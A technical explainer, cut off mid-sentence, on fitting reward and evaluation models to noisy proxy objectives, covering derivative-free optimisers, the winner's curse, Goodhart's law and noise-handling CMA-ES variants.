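# Fitting reward and evaluation models to noisy proxy objectives

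## Fitting a reward or evaluation model to a measurement that is noisy and indirect

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in some environment, by giving it a numerical reward for what it does. Developers have to decide what earns reward and how much, and they often leave the details to a computer search that repeatedly tries a setting, trains an agent on it, and measures how well the agent does. Similar searches tune the functions that chess programs use to compare positions and translation systems use to compare candidate translations. The measurements in these searches usually depend a good deal on luck, and they stand in for something nobody can measure directly.

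*Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical fitting task. The agent's reward is a mix of signals with three weights that change during training. Each weight follows a line that can bend at evenly spaced points, which leaves fifteen numbers to choose. For each set of fifteen, the program trains an agent from scratch, runs it for 50 episodes (attempts at the task) and averages what it earns under the task reward alone. An evolutionary algorithm uses these averages to generate new sets.

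Training on the plain task reward would be simpler, but that reward is sparse, so the agent has little to learn from. The reward that trains an agent best may not be the one that describes the goal. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, traces this view to the optimal-reward framework of Singh and colleagues, which selects reward functions by how well agents perform across a range of environments.

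### True objective, proxy and score

A reward model is a function with adjustable parameters that scores an AI system's behaviour so that developers can train or select the system. In work on language models the term usually means a neural network trained on human preferences, but the wider definition used here also covers, for example, a schedule of fifteen numbers. An evaluation model also has adjustable parameters, but it scores options, such as chess positions or possible translations, so that a system can choose among them. A candidate, written θ, is one complete setting of the parameters.

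Three quantities belong to each candidate. The true objective J(θ) is what the designers want the fitted model to bring about. The proxy objective P(θ) is the measurable quantity that the optimiser gets in its place, averaged over as many measurements as anyone could wish for. What the optimiser actually receives is a measured score:

Y(θ) = P(θ) + ε

Here ε is the evaluation noise, the random variation in the score of one fixed candidate. It averages out to zero.

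In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) want agents that do well in environments whose physics differ from those in training, so J is the average return over all such environments. They have no access to that average, so they explicitly substitute the average over a fixed set of validation environments. Their method has an inner loop, which trains an agent on a given reward, and an outer loop, which changes the reward's parameters according to the validation score.

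Whether an error counts as noise or as the proxy's own error depends on what the designer can resample. If the designer could sample new validation environments for every measurement, part of the difference between P and J would become noise and could be averaged away. With a fixed set of environments, that part remains. The schedule search similarly uses fixed seeds, training every agent with random seed 42 and testing every agent with seed 123. This makes the search easier to repeat, but a schedule that happens to suit seed 42 will score higher every time, and repeating the measurement on the same seed won't reveal why.

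### Searching without a gradient

Most machine learning adjusts parameters by following a gradient, the slope of the score with respect to each parameter. For the searches described above, the slope is often zero or undefined. Suppose a chess program values a bishop at 3.20 pawns and its developers try 3.21. In most positions the program picks the same move as before, so every game in a short match may end the same way, leaving the score unchanged. At some slightly higher value one move changes, a draw becomes a loss, and the score jumps. The same happens when a reward model is scored by how many pairs of answers it ranks correctly, because the score changes only when a pair swaps places. An objective with such jumps, kinks or flat stretches is called nonsmooth. Averaging over very many games smooths out the steps, but a single measurement of practical size rarely shows a usable slope.

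When a score comes out of a whole training run, its gradient with respect to the reward weights is hard to compute. A small change in a weight alters the agent's first update, which alters what the agent does next and hence the data for all later updates. Computing the gradient is sometimes possible, and Metoyer lists work by Sorg and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues that improves reward parameters by gradient ascent. But these methods require a record of the agent's behaviour, and in the setting of Usaratniwart and colleagues the validation environments return only one number.

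An exhaustive grid search is practical when there are very few parameters. *Exploration Through Introspection* (2026) searched a grid of three reward weights together with different models of pain. It scored 312,130 reward functions in each of two environments by how long the simulated agent spent at food, averaged over 300 lifetimes. A grid with ten values for each of fifteen parameters would need 10¹⁵ training runs, so larger searches have to select which combinations to try.

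Derivative-free optimisers, which use measured scores or rankings instead of computed gradients, are the usual choice. *Derivative-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Qian and Yu, 2021) describes the loop that most of them share: sample some candidates, measure them, update a model of where good candidates lie, and sample again from that model. Four families matter for reward and evaluation models.

Simplex search, whose standard form is the Nelder–Mead method, keeps one more candidate than there are parameters, so with two parameters the candidates form a triangle. It repeatedly replaces the worst candidate, usually by reflecting it through the others, and moves the candidates closer together when it finds nothing better.

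Evolution strategies draw a batch of candidates from a probability distribution and move the distribution towards those that scored well. *SMC-ES* (2026) describes CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) as the best known of these methods. CMA-ES uses a multivariate normal distribution with a full covariance matrix, so it also adapts to parameters that need to change together.

Random-perturbation methods such as SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) shift all parameters at once in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, measure the score at both points, and use the difference to make a rough estimate of the slope. Each step needs only two measurements, however many parameters there are.

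Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all measurements so far, which gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every untried candidate. It then measures candidates with a high predicted score, a large uncertainty, or both.

All four methods rely on comparing measured scores, so a score that is good by chance can lead any of them in the wrong direction, though the failures look different by method.

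### Noise, the proxy gap and incomplete search

When a fitted model disappoints, the cause may be evaluation noise, a proxy that differs from the true objective, or a search that never found the proxy's best point. Write θ̂ for the candidate that the search returns. The amount by which its score flatters it is

Y(θ̂) − J(θ̂) = ε + [P(θ̂) − J(θ̂)]

The term in brackets is the proxy gap, the difference between the proxy and the true objective that remains after unlimited measurement. Incomplete search does not appear in this equation because it does not make the score misleading. It causes a separate loss in proxy value, P(θ_P) − P(θ̂), where θ_P is the candidate with the highest proxy value in the space.

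Quadrupling the number of independent measurements halves the standard deviation of ε. A better optimiser or more candidates reduces the loss from incomplete search. Reducing the proxy gap requires a better proxy or some direct evidence about J, because neither more measurement nor better search affects it.

In practice the three interact. Noise ranks some worse candidates above better ones, which makes a search stall or wander, so some apparent weakness in the optimiser is due to poor measurement. The effect of search also depends on the gap between P and J. If the highest values of P lie where P and J disagree most, a stronger optimiser brings the agent closer to those places, and a weak one may do less harm.

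### The winner's curse

When a designer measures several sets of reward weights and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is too high on average, even if each set's score is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed this for decision analysis, where the investment with the best estimated value tends to earn less than the estimate.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a two-step proof. Let w be the winner and b the candidate that is truly best on the proxy. Then

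Y(w) − P(w) ≥ Y(w) − P(b) ≥ Y(b) − P(b)

The left inequality holds because b is truly at least as good as w, and the right one holds because w has the highest score. The best candidate, b, is fixed before any measurement, so its score is unbiased and the last difference averages zero. The winner's overstatement therefore averages at least zero. This result holds without assuming a normal distribution or independence between candidates.

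The size of the optimizer's curse depends on the number of candidates and how much they really differ. With independent normal noise, Smith and Winkler found an average overstatement of 0.85 noise standard deviations for three equally good candidates and 1.54 for ten. Real differences between the candidates reduce the overstatement, but less than the original article reported. For three candidates spaced one noise standard deviation apart, the article gave a figure of 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) changed to 0.54 in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* after a reader pointed out a simulation error.

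For a whole population of candidates the normal case can be worked out exactly. Let the proxy values have mean m and standard deviation s, let the noise have standard deviation e, and let everything be normal and independent. The scores then have variance s² + e², and the best estimate of a candidate's proxy value given its score y is

E[P | Y = y] = m + h(y − m), with h = s² / (s² + e²)

The shrinkage factor h is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. If half of that variance is luck, the best estimate of any candidate's true lead over the average is half its measured lead.

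On average, the top score among K candidates exceeds m by κ√(s² + e²), where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give κ as 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen; for a hundred it is about 2.51. Multiplying the winner's measured lead over m by h gives its true lead on the proxy.

If 100 candidates have true success rates with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, their scores have a standard deviation of about 0.112. This much noise is realistic, since measuring a success rate near one half over 25 episodes produces it. The highest-scoring candidate then scores about 0.28 above the average. The shrinkage factor is 0.0025 / 0.0125, or 0.2, so that candidate's true success rate is about 0.056 above average, and the other four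 fifths of its measured lead is due to noise.

The winner's score therefore overstates its own true value by about 0.224. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that some authors instead measure the curse as the winning estimate minus the value of the truly best option. The best of these 100 candidates is on average 0.125 above the mean, so the curse is only about 0.155 by that definition.

The designer in the example could also have used the 100 measurements better. Measuring 25 candidates four times each, instead of 100 candidates once each, would have given a winner whose true value was about 0.07 above average, rather than 0.056. This holds for picking once from a random batch. The trade-off is harder for an optimiser that uses each measurement to decide where to look next.

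Smith and Winkler propose ranking candidates by the shrunken estimate instead of the raw score. If all candidates have the same noise and the same prior, the order stays the same and only the expected leads get smaller. With unequal noise, the order can change. A candidate that leads by 0.20 on a single measurement shrinks to 0.04 in the example above, while one that leads by 0.10 on the average of sixteen measurements shrinks only to 0.08 and should rank higher. This method needs a value for s, the real spread among candidates, and Ben-Haim objects that it is not obvious where such distributions should come from.

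Hu and Tang tested the arithmetic on language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better. The selection step is the same, though these are not reward models. They also scored the candidates on 600 held-out questions to approximate their true scores. With 16 test questions, the winner's real lead over its generation was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the setting. Across their settings, the normal model predicted this fraction with a mean absolute error of 0.064. Using the actual distribution of effects instead of the normal curve reduced the error to 0.034, because the normal model gives the scores too much weight where a few candidates are extremely bad.

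They also show that noise alone can make a system worse. Suppose the candidates barely differ and all are slightly worse than the current setting. A rule that draws fresh test questions each time and keeps any candidate that scores better will sometimes accept one by luck. Real performance then gradually declines, even though every accepted change was measured as a gain.

### Goodhart's law

If the designer in the example could measure the proxy P without noise for all 100 candidates, the winner really would be 0.125 above average on it. But suppose P and the true objective J each have a standard deviation of 0.05 and correlate at 0.6. For normal variables with equal spread, the expected lead on J is the correlation times the lead on P. The winner is therefore only about 0.075 better than average on J, and the 0.05 difference between the two leads is the proxy gap.

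The table shows both examples together, still with 100 candidates and noise independent of everything else. All figures are leads over the average candidate.

| Measurements per candidate | Measured score | Proxy | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.280 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| 4 | 0.177 | 0.089 | 0.053 |
| 16 | 0.140 | 0.112 | 0.067 |
| 100 | 0.128 | 0.123 | 0.074 |
| No noise | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.075 |

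Going from one measurement to sixteen doubles the true gain. With more measurements, the gain (last column) levels off at 0.075, while selecting on J itself would have given 0.125.

A designer who only knows that the winner disappointed cannot tell whether luck or the proxy gap was responsible. Measuring the winner again with fresh randomness shows how much of its score was luck, but detecting the gap requires evidence about the true objective, J. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What causes post-decision disappointment?*, attempted a similar separation for 5,610 Californian highway contracts, which together cost $2.77 billion more than the winning bids. They attributed about 24% of the overrun to systematically low bids and the rest to selecting the lowest bid. In one of their simulations, systematic bias caused 44% of the disappointment, but a standard regression on the winners alone attributed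 all of it to that bias. Their systematic bias is simpler than a proxy gap, though, because it shifts all candidates equally and leaves their order unchanged. A proxy gap differs from candidate to candidate, so it can change which one wins.

That variation explains Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The best-known version is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The difference P − J may well average zero across all candidates, but not among those with a high P, because a large P − J is one way to get a high P. Selecting on the proxy therefore also selects for its errors. This is the winner's curse again, except that the error is a property of the candidate and recurs at every new measurement.

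With normally distributed variables, this is fairly harmless. Raising the number of candidates from 100 to 10,000 increases the winner's lead to about 0.19 on the proxy and about 0.12 on the true objective. The gap widens, but the true objective still rises, and in this model it would rise with any amount of search. The model therefore cannot produce overoptimisation, in which the true objective falls as the proxy rises. Researchers have measured this effect in language models.

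In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model a measure as the goal plus an independent discrepancy, and ask how measure and goal correlate among the top-scoring options. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, that correlation fades very slowly. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, the correlation turns negative and further maximisation does damage. For thick tails, they suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. With an overall correlation of 0.9, keeping less than the top 49% of options can already be counterproductive, and keeping only the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Picking one candidate out of 100 at a correlation of 0.6 is far outside that limit. Whether it does harm depends on the tails, and designers have seldom seen enough of them to judge.

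Independence between the goal and the discrepancy is also an assumption. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) does not make this assumption, and constructs a case where the largest discrepancies tend to occur where the goal value is low. Searching for a high measured value then leads to options that do poorly on the goal.

A correlation of 0.6 also describes only the candidates it was measured on, and an optimiser is meant to find candidates unlike them. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an extreme example in which a predictive model is accurate and well calibrated on data from randomly assigned treatments. The analysts also check it on separate data, which should rule out ordinary overfitting. They then choose the treatment that the model rates highest. That treatment lies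 at the edge of the range, where there were few data and the model is wrong, and its real benefit is zero.

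## Standard optimisers on test functions with known noise

In a real reward search, nobody knows the best candidate, so nobody can measure how far the returned one is from it. Researchers therefore compare optimisers on test functions, which are formulas whose lowest point they can calculate. They add random noise of a chosen size, give the optimiser only the noisy values, and then check the true value of the point it returns. The same function is both the proxy and the true objective, so the proxy gap is zero and any failure comes from the noise or the search itself. This literature mostly minimises, so lower values are better in what follows.

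### How often noise reverses a ranking

Take two candidates whose true costs differ by Δ, and measure each one n times with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ. Each average then has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Both averages contribute noise to the difference between them, which therefore has a variance of 2σ²/n and a standard deviation of σ√2/√n. The worse candidate comes out ahead when this noise outweighs Δ, and the probability of that is

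P(false ranking) = Φ(−Δ√n / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

With Δ = 0.02 and σ = 0.1, the worse candidate wins about 40% of the time after three measurements of each candidate, and about 8% of the time after 100. Reducing this to 1% takes 271 measurements of each. If each measurement averages 25 episodes, as in the earlier success-rate example, 100 measurements require 2,500 episodes per candidate.

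Noise causes more false rankings as a search approaches the optimum, so a fixed number of measurements per candidate that works well at the start will be too small later. Near the minimum of a smooth function, the function's value rises with the square of the distance from the minimum. When a search halves that distance, the differences between its candidates' values fall to about a quarter, and it needs about sixteen times as many measurements per candidate to keep the same rate of false rankings.

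### Nelder–Mead collapses around a lucky vertex

The candidates in Nelder–Mead are the vertices of a simplex, such as the triangle for two parameters. Call the worst vertex w and the centre of all the others c. Each round uses up to four moves:

- Reflection measures r = c + (c − w), the mirror image of the worst vertex. If r scores better than the second-worst vertex but doesn't beat the best, it replaces w.
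- Expansion follows if r beats the best vertex. The method also measures c + 2(c − w), twice as far out, and keeps the better of the two new points.
- Contraction follows if r fails to beat the second-worst vertex. The method measures a point halfway between c and the better of r and w, and keeps the new point if it improves on that better one.
- Shrinking follows if the contraction fails. Every vertex except the best moves halfway towards the best, and the method measures the moved vertices again.

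Nelder–Mead uses only the order of the scores, so noise does no harm while the vertices' true scores differ by much more than its standard deviation, σ. A vertex with a lucky score causes trouble because the standard method never measures it again. Suppose lower scores are better, σ is 1, and a vertex with a true score of 10 is measured at 8. A new point with a true score of 9.5 is better, but it beats the recorded 8 only if its own noise is below −1.5, which happens about 7% of the time. Good new points therefore keep losing to the old measurement, and each shrink pulls the rest of the simplex towards the lucky vertex.

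Noise tends to make the simplex smaller, as a small calculation shows. If a triangle is so small that the true costs at its vertices hardly differ, the differences between their scores are effectively pure noise. The reflected point is then equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth among the four points. Under the algorithm's rules, the first round ends in an expansion 5% of the time, a contraction 30% of the time and a shrink 20% of the time, and the triangle keeps its size in the remaining 45%. An expansion doubles the area, a contraction halves it and a shrink leaves a quarter of it, so the triangle is ten times as likely to get smaller as to get larger. In later rounds the odds favour getting smaller even more, because the vertices that survive are those with lucky scores.

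As the simplex shrinks, the true function values at its vertices also get closer together, which pushes the false-ranking probability towards one half and leads to more contractions. Eventually the vertices are close enough to trigger the usual stopping rule. The method then returns a point that may be far from the optimum, with a score that overstates how good the point is.

In *Modifications of the Nelder-Mead simplex method for stochastic simulation response optimization*, Barton and Ivey (1991) traced this false convergence to the rescaling and shrinking steps. The best remedy in their *Nelder-Mead Simplex Modifications for Simulation Optimization* (1996) changes only the shrink step. It measures the best vertex again at each shrink, so a lucky score doesn't last, and it reduces the simplex by 10% instead of 50%. The true function value at the returned point averaged 15% lower than with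 the original method, but the search took three times as many measurements. Two older rules for noisy responses did worse. *A Revised Simplex Search Procedure for Stochastic Simulation Response Surface Optimization* instead runs the method in three phases. Each later phase starts a fresh simplex where the previous one ended and shrinks it more gently.

Restarts also help with a failure that has nothing to do with noise. McKinnon (1998) constructed strictly convex functions of two parameters on which Nelder–Mead converges to a point that isn't a minimum. One of them is

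f(x, y) = 6x² + y + y² for x ≥ 0, and 360x² + y + y² for x < 0

The function's minimum is −0.25, at (0, −0.5). The starting triangle has vertices (0, 0), (1, 1) and roughly (0.843, −0.593), where the function's values are 0, 8 and 4.0. Reflecting (1, 1) gives a point on the steep side, at about (−0.157, −1.593), with a value of 9.8. The method therefore contracts to (0.711, 0.352), where the value is 3.5. In every later round, the reflection again lands on the steep side and the method contracts. The vertex (0, 0) stays the best throughout and the triangle collapses onto it, although the function still has a slope of 1 in the y direction there. Measuring each point more times would not help, because every value in this example is exact.

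### Finite differences and the size of the step

An optimiser that follows a slope can estimate it by measuring at x and at x + h, and dividing the difference by h. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, bound the error of this estimate for noise that never exceeds a known limit e. Their other assumption is that the slope changes by at most L per unit of distance. For one parameter the bound is

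error ≤ Lh/2 + 2e/h

The first term comes from curvature. Over a distance h, the function can differ from its tangent by up to Lh²/2, and dividing by h gives Lh/2. The second term comes from noise. The two measurements can be wrong by e in opposite directions, and dividing the combined error by h gives 2e/h. Increasing h raises the first term and lowers the second, and their sum is smallest at h = 2√(e/L), where it equals 2√(Le).

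With L = 1 and e = 0.01, the best step is 0.2 and the error is at most 0.2. A step of 0.001 raises the bound to about 20, so the estimate can be useless even for a steep slope. Software written for exact function values tends to use tiny steps. Kimiaei and Neumaier report in *Effective matrix adaptation strategy for noisy derivative-free optimization* that Matlab's FMINUNC, which estimates its gradients this way, does very poorly on noisy problems.

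Even with the best step, the estimate is unreliable near the optimum. For the function x²/2, which has L = 1 and slope x, the slope within 0.2 of the minimum is smaller than the possible error, so the estimate may point the wrong way. For d parameters, the error bound grows by a factor of √d.

Measuring on both sides of x reduces the error from curvature. The error bound becomes Mh²/6 + e/h, where M bounds how fast the curvature changes. With M = 1 and the same noise, the best step is about 0.31 and the error bound is about 0.05, a quarter of the one-sided figure. The two-sided method takes 2d measurements per gradient instead of d + 1, and it works only for functions smooth enough to have such an M.

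The bound makes no assumption about where the noise comes from, so Berahas and colleagues can also apply it to a nonsmooth function that stays within e of a smooth one. A score that moves in steps of 0.02 along a smooth trend is one example, with e = 0.01. The best h is again 0.2, which spans many steps, whereas a much smaller h would usually give a slope of exactly zero. Repeating measurements doesn't reduce the error from these steps, but it does reduce the error from independent random noise, which gives the slope estimate a standard deviation of σ√2/(h√n) after n measurements at each point.

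Methods that perturb all parameters at random, such as SPSA, also divide by a step length and face the same trade-off. Berahas and colleagues report that these methods must average over at least about as many random directions as there are parameters, and usually considerably more, to match the accuracy of ordinary finite differences. They see no advantage in random directions for standard line-search optimisers, though they allow that randomness could help in noisy settings that nobody has analysed yet.

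### CMA-ES wanders instead of collapsing

In each round, CMA-ES draws λ candidates from a normal distribution with mean m and covariance r²C. The number r is the step size, and the matrix C sets the shape of the cloud of candidates. By default λ is 4 plus 3 ln d, with the second part rounded down, which means eight candidates for four parameters and twelve for fifteen. The algorithm ranks the candidates and moves the mean towards the better half:

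m_new = m + Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − m)

Here xᵢ is the candidate ranked i-th. *CMA-ES with Adaptive Reevaluation for Multiplicative Noise* (Uchida, Nishihara and Shirakawa, 2024) uses weights of 0.53, 0.29, 0.14 and 0.04 for the top four of eight candidates, so the first has more influence than the other three together.

CMA-ES sets the step size from a running sum of the mean's recent moves, with older moves counting for less. It increases the step size when successive moves point the same way, which makes the sum longer than random moves would, and decreases it when the moves cancel out and the sum is shorter. The matrix C stretches along the directions in which the mean has been moving and the better candidates lie, and it contracts in the others. In a long narrow valley, this turns a round cloud of candidates into one that lies along the valley.

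All three updates depend on the ranking. Kimiaei and Neumaier point out that high noise can misrank the candidates, so the weights go to the wrong ones and the mean moves in a poor direction. If the scores are pure noise, the mean moves randomly, and the average length of the running sum is exactly the length at which the step size stays constant. The cloud of candidates therefore drifts without collapsing, unlike the simplex in Nelder–Mead. CMA-ES also draws and measures new candidates in every round, so a lucky score influences the mean once and then remains only in the running sums.

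*Improving CMA-ES convergence speed, efficiency, and reliability in noisy robot optimization problems* (Martin and Collins, 2026) reports this pattern in simulations with various fixed measurement times. Runs with very short measurements progressed quickly at first and then levelled off well above the minimum. Many came within 5% of the minimum cost and then drifted out again. Longer measurements slowed the descent but brought the runs closer to the minimum and kept them there.

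Martin and Collins judge each run by the true cost of its mean m, and the other CMA-ES tests described below use the same measure. A designer who instead takes the best-scoring candidate of the whole run is fully exposed to the winner's curse. A single lucky score affects the mean less, because the mean combines many candidates from several rounds.

### A limit for every derivative-free method

Cleverer algorithms can only partly make up for noise. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, prove a lower bound that holds for any method that sees only noisy function values. After T measurements, its expected excess over the minimum cost, on the hardest function of the class they study, is at least

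constant × √(dσ²/T)

Methods that receive noisy gradients can achieve an error proportional to 1/T after T measurements on the same kind of function. They need about ten times as many measurements to reduce the error tenfold, while a derivative-free method needs a hundred times as many. Without noise, the two kinds of method improve at nearly the same rate, apart from a factor that depends on the number of parameters.

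The theorem covers strongly convex functions, which everywhere curve upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola. Their gradients must change at a limited rate, and their minimum must lie inside the bounded convex region where the method may measure. The theorem also requires at least eight parameters and enough measurements. Each measurement has its own noise, with mean zero and variance σ². These functions are easy by the standards of reward search because they have a single valley and no jumps. The worst case over all convex functions is at least as bad, since that class includes these functions.

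The proof uses a family of bowl-shaped functions that have the same shape but different minima, which lie at corners of a small cube. Inside the cube, their values differ by at most a multiple of the square of its width. If the cube is narrow enough, T noisy measurements aren't enough to identify the real function, and a method that picks the wrong corner ends up above the true minimum. The widest cube for which this argument works gives the bound.

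That cube shrinks as T grows, and the method can measure only inside it, so the result is less general than it looks. If a designer knows that the cost is a parabola and can measure far from the optimum, fitting a curve to widely spaced points locates the minimum with an error proportional to 1/√T. The excess cost is proportional to the square of that error, so it falls as 1/T. This explains how some test results can beat the 1/√T rate, but designers rarely know the function's shape when searching for a reward.

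Jamieson and colleagues also study methods that receive only noisy comparisons between two candidates. With normal noise, these methods can achieve the same 1/√T rate as methods that receive function values, although their error grows faster with the number of parameters. If comparisons were right with a fixed probability above one half, however close the two candidates, the error would fall exponentially. The 1/√T rate is slower because comparisons become less reliable near the optimum, as the false-ranking formula implies.

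Independent noise is also an essential assumption. Ye (2025), in *Explicit and Non-asymptotic Query Complexities of Rank-Based Zeroth-order Algorithm*, analyses a search that ranks all the candidates in a round under the same random draw (common random numbers). On strongly convex functions, it needs a number of measurements proportional to 1/error, the same rate as methods that use noisy gradients. Ye assumes that the function is smooth for each individual draw, which rules out a score that jumps when the result of a single game changes.

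### Measuring again when the ranking is uncertain

The simplest remedy is to measure every candidate n times and rank the averages, but n is hard to choose. A large n wastes measurements at the start, when candidates differ a lot, and a small n fails near the end. One established variant, UH-CMA-ES (UH for uncertainty handling), remeasures some candidates and counts how many places they move in the ranking. If they move too much, it increases n for the next round. Otherwise, some versions reduce n.

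Dinu, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Re-evaluation Method for Evolution Strategy under Additive Noise*, calculate n instead. Their method, AR-CMA-ES, estimates how much one round is expected to improve the true cost for a given n, and chooses the n with the greatest expected improvement per measurement. It takes more measurements when the noise is higher and fewer when the slope is steeper. For these estimates, it measures the noise level before the search begins and, in each round, fits a statistical model to the candidates to estimate the function's curvature. It also replaces the usual rank-based weights with weights based on the measured costs.

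AR-CMA-ES was tested on ten standard functions with noise variances of 1, 10 and 100, with 20 runs per setting. With 20 parameters and ten million measurements, it came within 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the minimum cost in about 27% of all its runs. UH-CMA-ES did so in 9% of its runs, a fixed schedule that raises n tenfold at each of three stages in 12%, and a version that adapts its learning rate in 14%. A version that adapts its population size never did. The lead depends on the threshold, however. With a billion measurements, AR-CMA-ES and UH-CMA-ES both came within 10⁻⁵ in about 60% of runs.

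An error of 4 × 10⁻⁵ is very small for ten million measurements. With noise of standard deviation 1, taking them all at a single point would determine the function's value there only to within about 3 × 10⁻⁴. A search can do better because it only needs to locate the minimum, and it can use measurements from points further out, where the function's values differ more.

Dinu and colleagues list the limits of their method. It assumes noise of constant size, and in very noisy settings it may need an enormous number of measurements. On a nonsmooth version of one test function, it did a hundred times worse than plain CMA-ES because the curvature it is meant to estimate doesn't exist there. The budgets also make the method, as tested, impractical for many reward searches, since ten million measurements are not feasible when each one is a complete training run.

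### Larger populations and noise that grows with the cost

Another way to use extra measurements is to draw more candidates in each round and measure each once. The weighted average over a larger group cancels some of the noise. Reducing the learning rate has a similar effect, since it averages over several rounds. Uchida and colleagues show that both approaches are sound for Gaussian noise of constant size, but can lead the search away from the optimum if the noise is multiplicative, meaning it grows in proportion to the objective value.

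Suppose the noise has a standard deviation equal to the true cost. A good candidate with a cost of 1 then scores below −1 about 2% of the time, since this takes noise two standard deviations below the mean. A bad candidate with a cost of 10 needs only 1.1 standard deviations, so it scores below −1 about 14% of the time. The bad candidate therefore gets one of these very best scores about six times as often as the good one. Measuring each candidate repeatedly corrects this, since the averages converge to 1 and 10. Drawing more candidates doesn't, because it adds more bad candidates with extremely lucky scores.

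Their own variant, RA-CMA-ES, therefore adapts the number of repeated measurements. It splits each candidate's measurements into two halves, ranks all candidates separately by each half, and computes how CMA-ES would update its distribution from each ranking. If the two updates agree closely, it takes fewer measurements in the next round, and if they disagree, it takes more. Two different rankings can lead to nearly the same update, so comparing updates allows for ranking errors that hardly matter. The method also adapts its learning rate.

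Uchida and colleagues tested RA-CMA-ES on eight functions of ten parameters. With the strongest multiplicative noise, only RA-CMA-ES and UH-CMA-ES, the two methods that measure candidates repeatedly, could still improve the mean. UH-CMA-ES was ahead early, while RA-CMA-ES finished ahead on several functions but did much worse on the Ackley function. With constant noise, RA-CMA-ES beat UH-CMA-ES in most settings and was about level with the CMA-ES versions that adapt the population size or the learning rate.

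In Dinu and colleagues' tests of AR-CMA-ES, by contrast, adapting the population size never reached the target under constant noise. But their target was an error 25 times smaller than the 10⁻³ at which Uchida and colleagues stopped counting, and their problem had twice as many parameters. A larger population may well be enough to find a rough optimum but not a precise one. Each group had also designed the method that did best in its own comparison.

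### Measuring longer where candidates are hard to tell apart

Martin and Collins designed AS-CMA for tuning exoskeletons, devices that help a person walk, to minimise the energy the person uses. Each setting takes minutes to measure, and every change of setting adds time while the body adapts, so returning to settings already measured is unattractive. AS-CMA instead decides how long to measure each setting before it starts measuring.

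AS-CMA estimates the cost difference between each candidate and its nearest neighbour in the current round by multiplying the distance between them by an estimate of the local slope. It then picks a measurement time for which this expected difference is 1.3 times the noise in the difference between two measurements. By the false-ranking formula, this accepts a 10% chance of putting the two in the wrong order. If two candidates have costs near 1 and are expected to differ by 0.1, each measurement may have noise of about 5%. If they are expected to differ by only 0.02, the noise must be about 1%, which takes much longer measurements.

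In simulations on four test functions with 100 runs each, AS-CMA came within 5% of the function's minimum and stayed there in 393 of 400 runs. It got there 24% to 65% faster than CMA-ES with the best fixed measurement time for each function, though on the Levy function the difference could have been due to chance. The best fixed times ranged from two to four minutes, and a designer could not know the right one in advance.

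Martin and Collins also ran Bayesian optimisation and KL-KG, an earlier CMA-ES variant that first measures all candidates briefly, then gives extra measurements to those most likely to change the update. The table shows the time each needed to reach 5% of the minimum, as a multiple of AS-CMA's time, using the best fixed measurement time for each competitor.

| Test function | Parameters | Bayesian optimisation: runs that succeeded | Bayesian optimisation: time | KL-KG: time |
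|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle exoskeleton model | 4 | 99% | 0.29 | 5.7 |
| Sphere | 20 | 99% | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Rosenbrock | 4 | 90% | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Levy | 4 | 42% | 6.0 | 3.9 |

On the first two functions, which each have one valley and parameters that contribute separately to the cost, Bayesian optimisation was two to three times as fast as AS-CMA. It took about six times as long as AS-CMA on the Rosenbrock function, whose parameters interact strongly, and on the Levy function, which has many local minima. The Levy figure understates the time Bayesian optimisation needed, because runs that never succeeded count only up to when they ended.

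The comparison isn't quite fair to Bayesian optimisation. The simulated noise grew with the cost, but the Bayesian optimiser assumed that it was constant. AS-CMA was given a curve relating measurement time to noise, nearly the same one that generated the noise in the simulations. Anyone using AS-CMA has to measure such a curve first. The test on a real exoskeleton had one participant, whose energy use fell by 42%, close to the 39% Martin and Collins expected from earlier experiments.

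In reward searches, the length of a measurement could be the number of test episodes or the number of training runs per candidate. These aren't interchangeable, because if most of the noise comes from the training run, adding test episodes will only give a more precise score for an agent that trained well by chance. A designer would need a noise curve for each before using AS-CMA's rule to assign effort.

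Adaptive re-evaluation also requires fresh randomness in each measurement. Kimiaei and Neumaier note that measuring the same point twice may return exactly the same value even when that value is wrong. This happens in the reward-schedule search, which uses fixed seeds. If the computation is fully repeatable, UH-CMA-ES would measure some schedules twice and find no change in the ranking, so it would not increase n. RA-CMA-ES would compute two identical updates and reduce its measurements to the minimum.

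## Machine translation: tuning a scoring model to an automatic metric

The test functions in the previous section were mostly smooth but noisy. Developers of statistical machine translation, the dominant approach before neural networks, worked with a score that was repeatable for the same parameters and translations but consisted entirely of flat stretches and jumps. In 2003 Franz Och published a search method that needs no slope because it finds every jump along a line in parameter space exactly.

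A statistical system generates many possible translations of a sentence and picks one with an evaluation model. Each translation e has d features, such as its log probability under a model of English and its log probability under a model of which phrases translate each other. The evaluation model computes a weighted sum of the features,

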